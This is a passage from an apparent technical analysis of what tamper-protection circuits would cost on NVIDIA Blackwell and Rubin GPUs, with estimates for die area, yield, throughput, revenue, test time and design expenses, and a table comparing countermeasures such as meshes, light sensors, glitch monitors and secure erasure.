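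Repairs also have to stop once the chip leaves the factory. Liu and colleagues count on spare parts to extend the lifetime of chips as they wear out, but a GPU that automatically replaced a worn-out shield wire would also replace one that an attacker had cut.

### The price of 1% of the area

Blackwell's dies are close to the reticle limit. They might have room to grow by about 3%, to the 826 square mm that Readly's magazine article gives for NVIDIA's earlier Ampere chip, but a designer should expect new circuits to displace existing ones.

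Tamper protection that takes up 1% of the two dies would occupy 16 square mm. If a compute block takes up 5 square mm, the protection would displace about three of the GPU's 160 blocks, or 2%. If the lost area is instead spread evenly over compute, cache and everything else, the loss is closer to 1%. NVIDIA lists 15 petaflops (15 thousand trillion operations per second) for Blackwell Ultra at four-bit precision, so a loss of 1% to 2% would be 0.15 to 0.3 petaflops. For Rubin, which NVIDIA rates at up to 50 petaflops, it would be 0.5 to 1 petaflops.

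Text generation often waits for memory, so it would probably lose less unless the area came from the cache. The designer could instead remove three of the 12 spare blocks. Throughput would stay the same and random defects would rarely use up the remaining spares, but NVIDIA would have less freedom to leave out slow blocks.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Blackwell's price at $30,000 to $40,000, according to TechRadar. If customers pay in proportion to throughput, a 1% throughput loss lowers revenue by $300 to $400 per GPU, and a 2% loss lowers it by $600 to $800. The silicon added for tamper protection costs about $9. Epoch AI assumes total shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs, so a 1% loss on all of them would lower revenue by $1.4 billion to $2 billion.

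Some circuits could move off the compute dies. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin has separate dies for input and output, which might have room for a security block. Another option is an active interposer, which contains transistors as well as wiring. Knechtel and colleagues cite a design in which logic fills only 2.68% of the interposer, little enough to avoid concerns about yield. But the B200's dies connect through tiny silicon bridges, according to Epoch AI, so NVIDIA would have to change the package to use a full-sized active interposer. Sensors in the interposer also couldn't detect a fault confined to a small part of the GPU die.

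### Combined estimates

The table gives each countermeasure's effect on yield, area and performance, both on the two GPU dies and in a 4 square mm security block. "M" marks values measured on a fabricated chip or FPGA, "X" marks values extrapolated from published results, and "A" marks values that rest mainly on assumptions. The yield column gives the share of otherwise good dies lost if the manufacturer can't repair the tamper circuit, at 0.1 defects per square cm.

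| Countermeasure | Coverage | Area | Power | Yield loss | Clock speed | Test time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Both dies | Under 0.1 mm² of logic, plus wiring space (A) | 4.5 to 9 W (A) | 4% (A) | Unknown; depends on lost power wiring | 0.1 s (A) | Low |
| Mesh | Security block | Under 0.01 mm² of logic (A) | 0.01 to 0.02 W (A) | 0.02% (A) | No loss expected (A) | Under 0.1 s (A) | Medium |
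| Light sensors for fault injection | Both dies | 48 to 448 mm² (X) | n/a | 2 to 20% (X) | No loss for inverter array (X) | Seconds with self-test; 73 minutes by laser (A) | Low |
| Light sensors for fault injection | Security block | 0.12 to 1.1 mm² (X) | n/a | 0.01 to 0.1% (X) | No loss for inverter array (X) | 11 s by laser (A) | Medium |
| Glitch monitors | Both dies | 9.6 mm² (X) | 7 W (X) | 0.5% (X) | No direct loss; may need more voltage margin (A) | 3 minutes (A) | Medium |
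| Glitch monitors | Security block | 0.024 mm² (X) | 0.018 W (X) | Under 0.01% (X) | No loss expected (A) | 0.5 s (A) | High |
| Dual-rail logic | All matrix units | 3.1 times as much per unit (X) | 31% of the original (X) | No extra loss (A) | 26 to 50% of the original (X) | An hour on sample chips (X) | Low |
| Dual-rail logic | One AES engine | 2.45 mm² at 180 nm (M) | 0.2 W (X) | 0.2% (X) | 26% of the original (M) | An hour on sample chips (X) | Medium |
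| Erasure | Keys and plaintext on both dies, and HBM | 1 mm² (A) | None in normal use (A) | 0.05% (A) | No loss expected (A) | 0.1 s (A) | Low |
| Freeze-resistant erasure | One AES engine | 1.6 mm² extra at 180 nm (X) | 0.03 W extra (M) | 0.2% (X) | 77% of the original (M) | Under 0.1 s (A) | Medium |

Power for the dual-rail matrix units assumes that they fill the same area as the originals and run at 26% of their clock speed.

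Protecting both dies without dual-rail logic takes about 59 square mm, or 3.7% of the silicon, with the smallest light sensors. If throughput falls in proportion, each GPU loses $1,100 to $1,500 in revenue, or $8,600 to $11,500 with the largest light sensors. The full set of defences for the security block takes 4 to 5 square mm, worth about $80 to $130. Most of that area is for circuits at their original 180 nm size, and they would shrink considerably on a GPU.

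Without repairs, the cheaper full-die set would spoil about 7% of otherwise good dies. Replacing them adds only about $65 to the cost of each GPU if the manufacturer finds the faults before packaging. But if a wafer shortage limits sales, the vendor has 7% fewer GPUs to sell, a loss of $2,000 to $2,700 per GPU when averaged over all those it could otherwise have made. Spare lines and replaceable sensors are then much more valuable.

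The clock column doesn't include latency, the delay before data arrives. Mike Borza of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that even a few extra clock cycles per memory access add up, which matters if the GPU encrypts its HBM so that it can be erased faster. In the same article, Scott Best of Rambus described running incorrect versions of a model alongside the correct one to confuse anyone measuring the power supply, as an alternative to protecting the arithmetic itself. He acknowledged that this also takes time and power and reduces performance.

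### Costs outside the die

Calibrating many glitch sensors adds to test costs, as He and colleagues warn. If each of 6,400 sensors took 30 milliseconds to calibrate, calibrating them one at a time would add just over three minutes per GPU. At an assumed $200 per hour for test equipment, that time would cost about $11. Calibrating 5 million GPUs this way would occupy 30 test machines around the clock for a year, so a manufacturer would want to calibrate many sensors at once.

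Light sensors are harder to test. Aiming a laser for a millisecond at each of the 4.4 million bulk-current sensors needed for both dies would take 73 minutes. Testing with a built-in current is much faster, but it doesn't prove that the sensors respond to light, so the manufacturer would still need laser tests on sample chips. If the tamper response blows fuses, the vendor can't test it in full on a GPU it intends to sell.

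Tamper protection also gets in the way of failure analysis. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC says high production volumes and a wide variety of products help it find and correct defects sooner. Opaque coatings, restricted test access and chips that erase themselves could slow this work. Lowering the defect density from 0.11 to 0.10 per square cm raises the Poisson yield of an 8 square cm die by 3.5 percentage points, nearly ten times the effect of a 1% change in die area. Even a modest delay in finding defects could therefore reduce the number of good dies more than the tamper circuits do.

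A vendor could keep the sensors inactive until the final factory test and make a few unprotected chips for its engineers. It would have to guard those chips closely, because an attacker could use them to study the layout. For GPUs returned from customers, the vendor needs a way to reopen test access after erasing all secrets, and that mechanism needs as much protection as the keys.

The design cost per GPU depends mainly on how many GPUs share it. Suppose 50 engineers spend two years on the protection at $300,000 per person per year, for a total of $30 million. Spread over 5 million GPUs, this is $6 each. If the vendor makes only 100,000 GPUs with the protection, as a separate version, it is $300 each, and a new set of manufacturing masks, assumed to cost $20 million, adds $200. Certification, including the GPUs destroyed in testing, might cost $3 million per generation, which adds $30. A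 separate version would add about $530 to the cost of each protected GPU, not counting any loss of throughput, but the vendor's other customers would avoid that loss.
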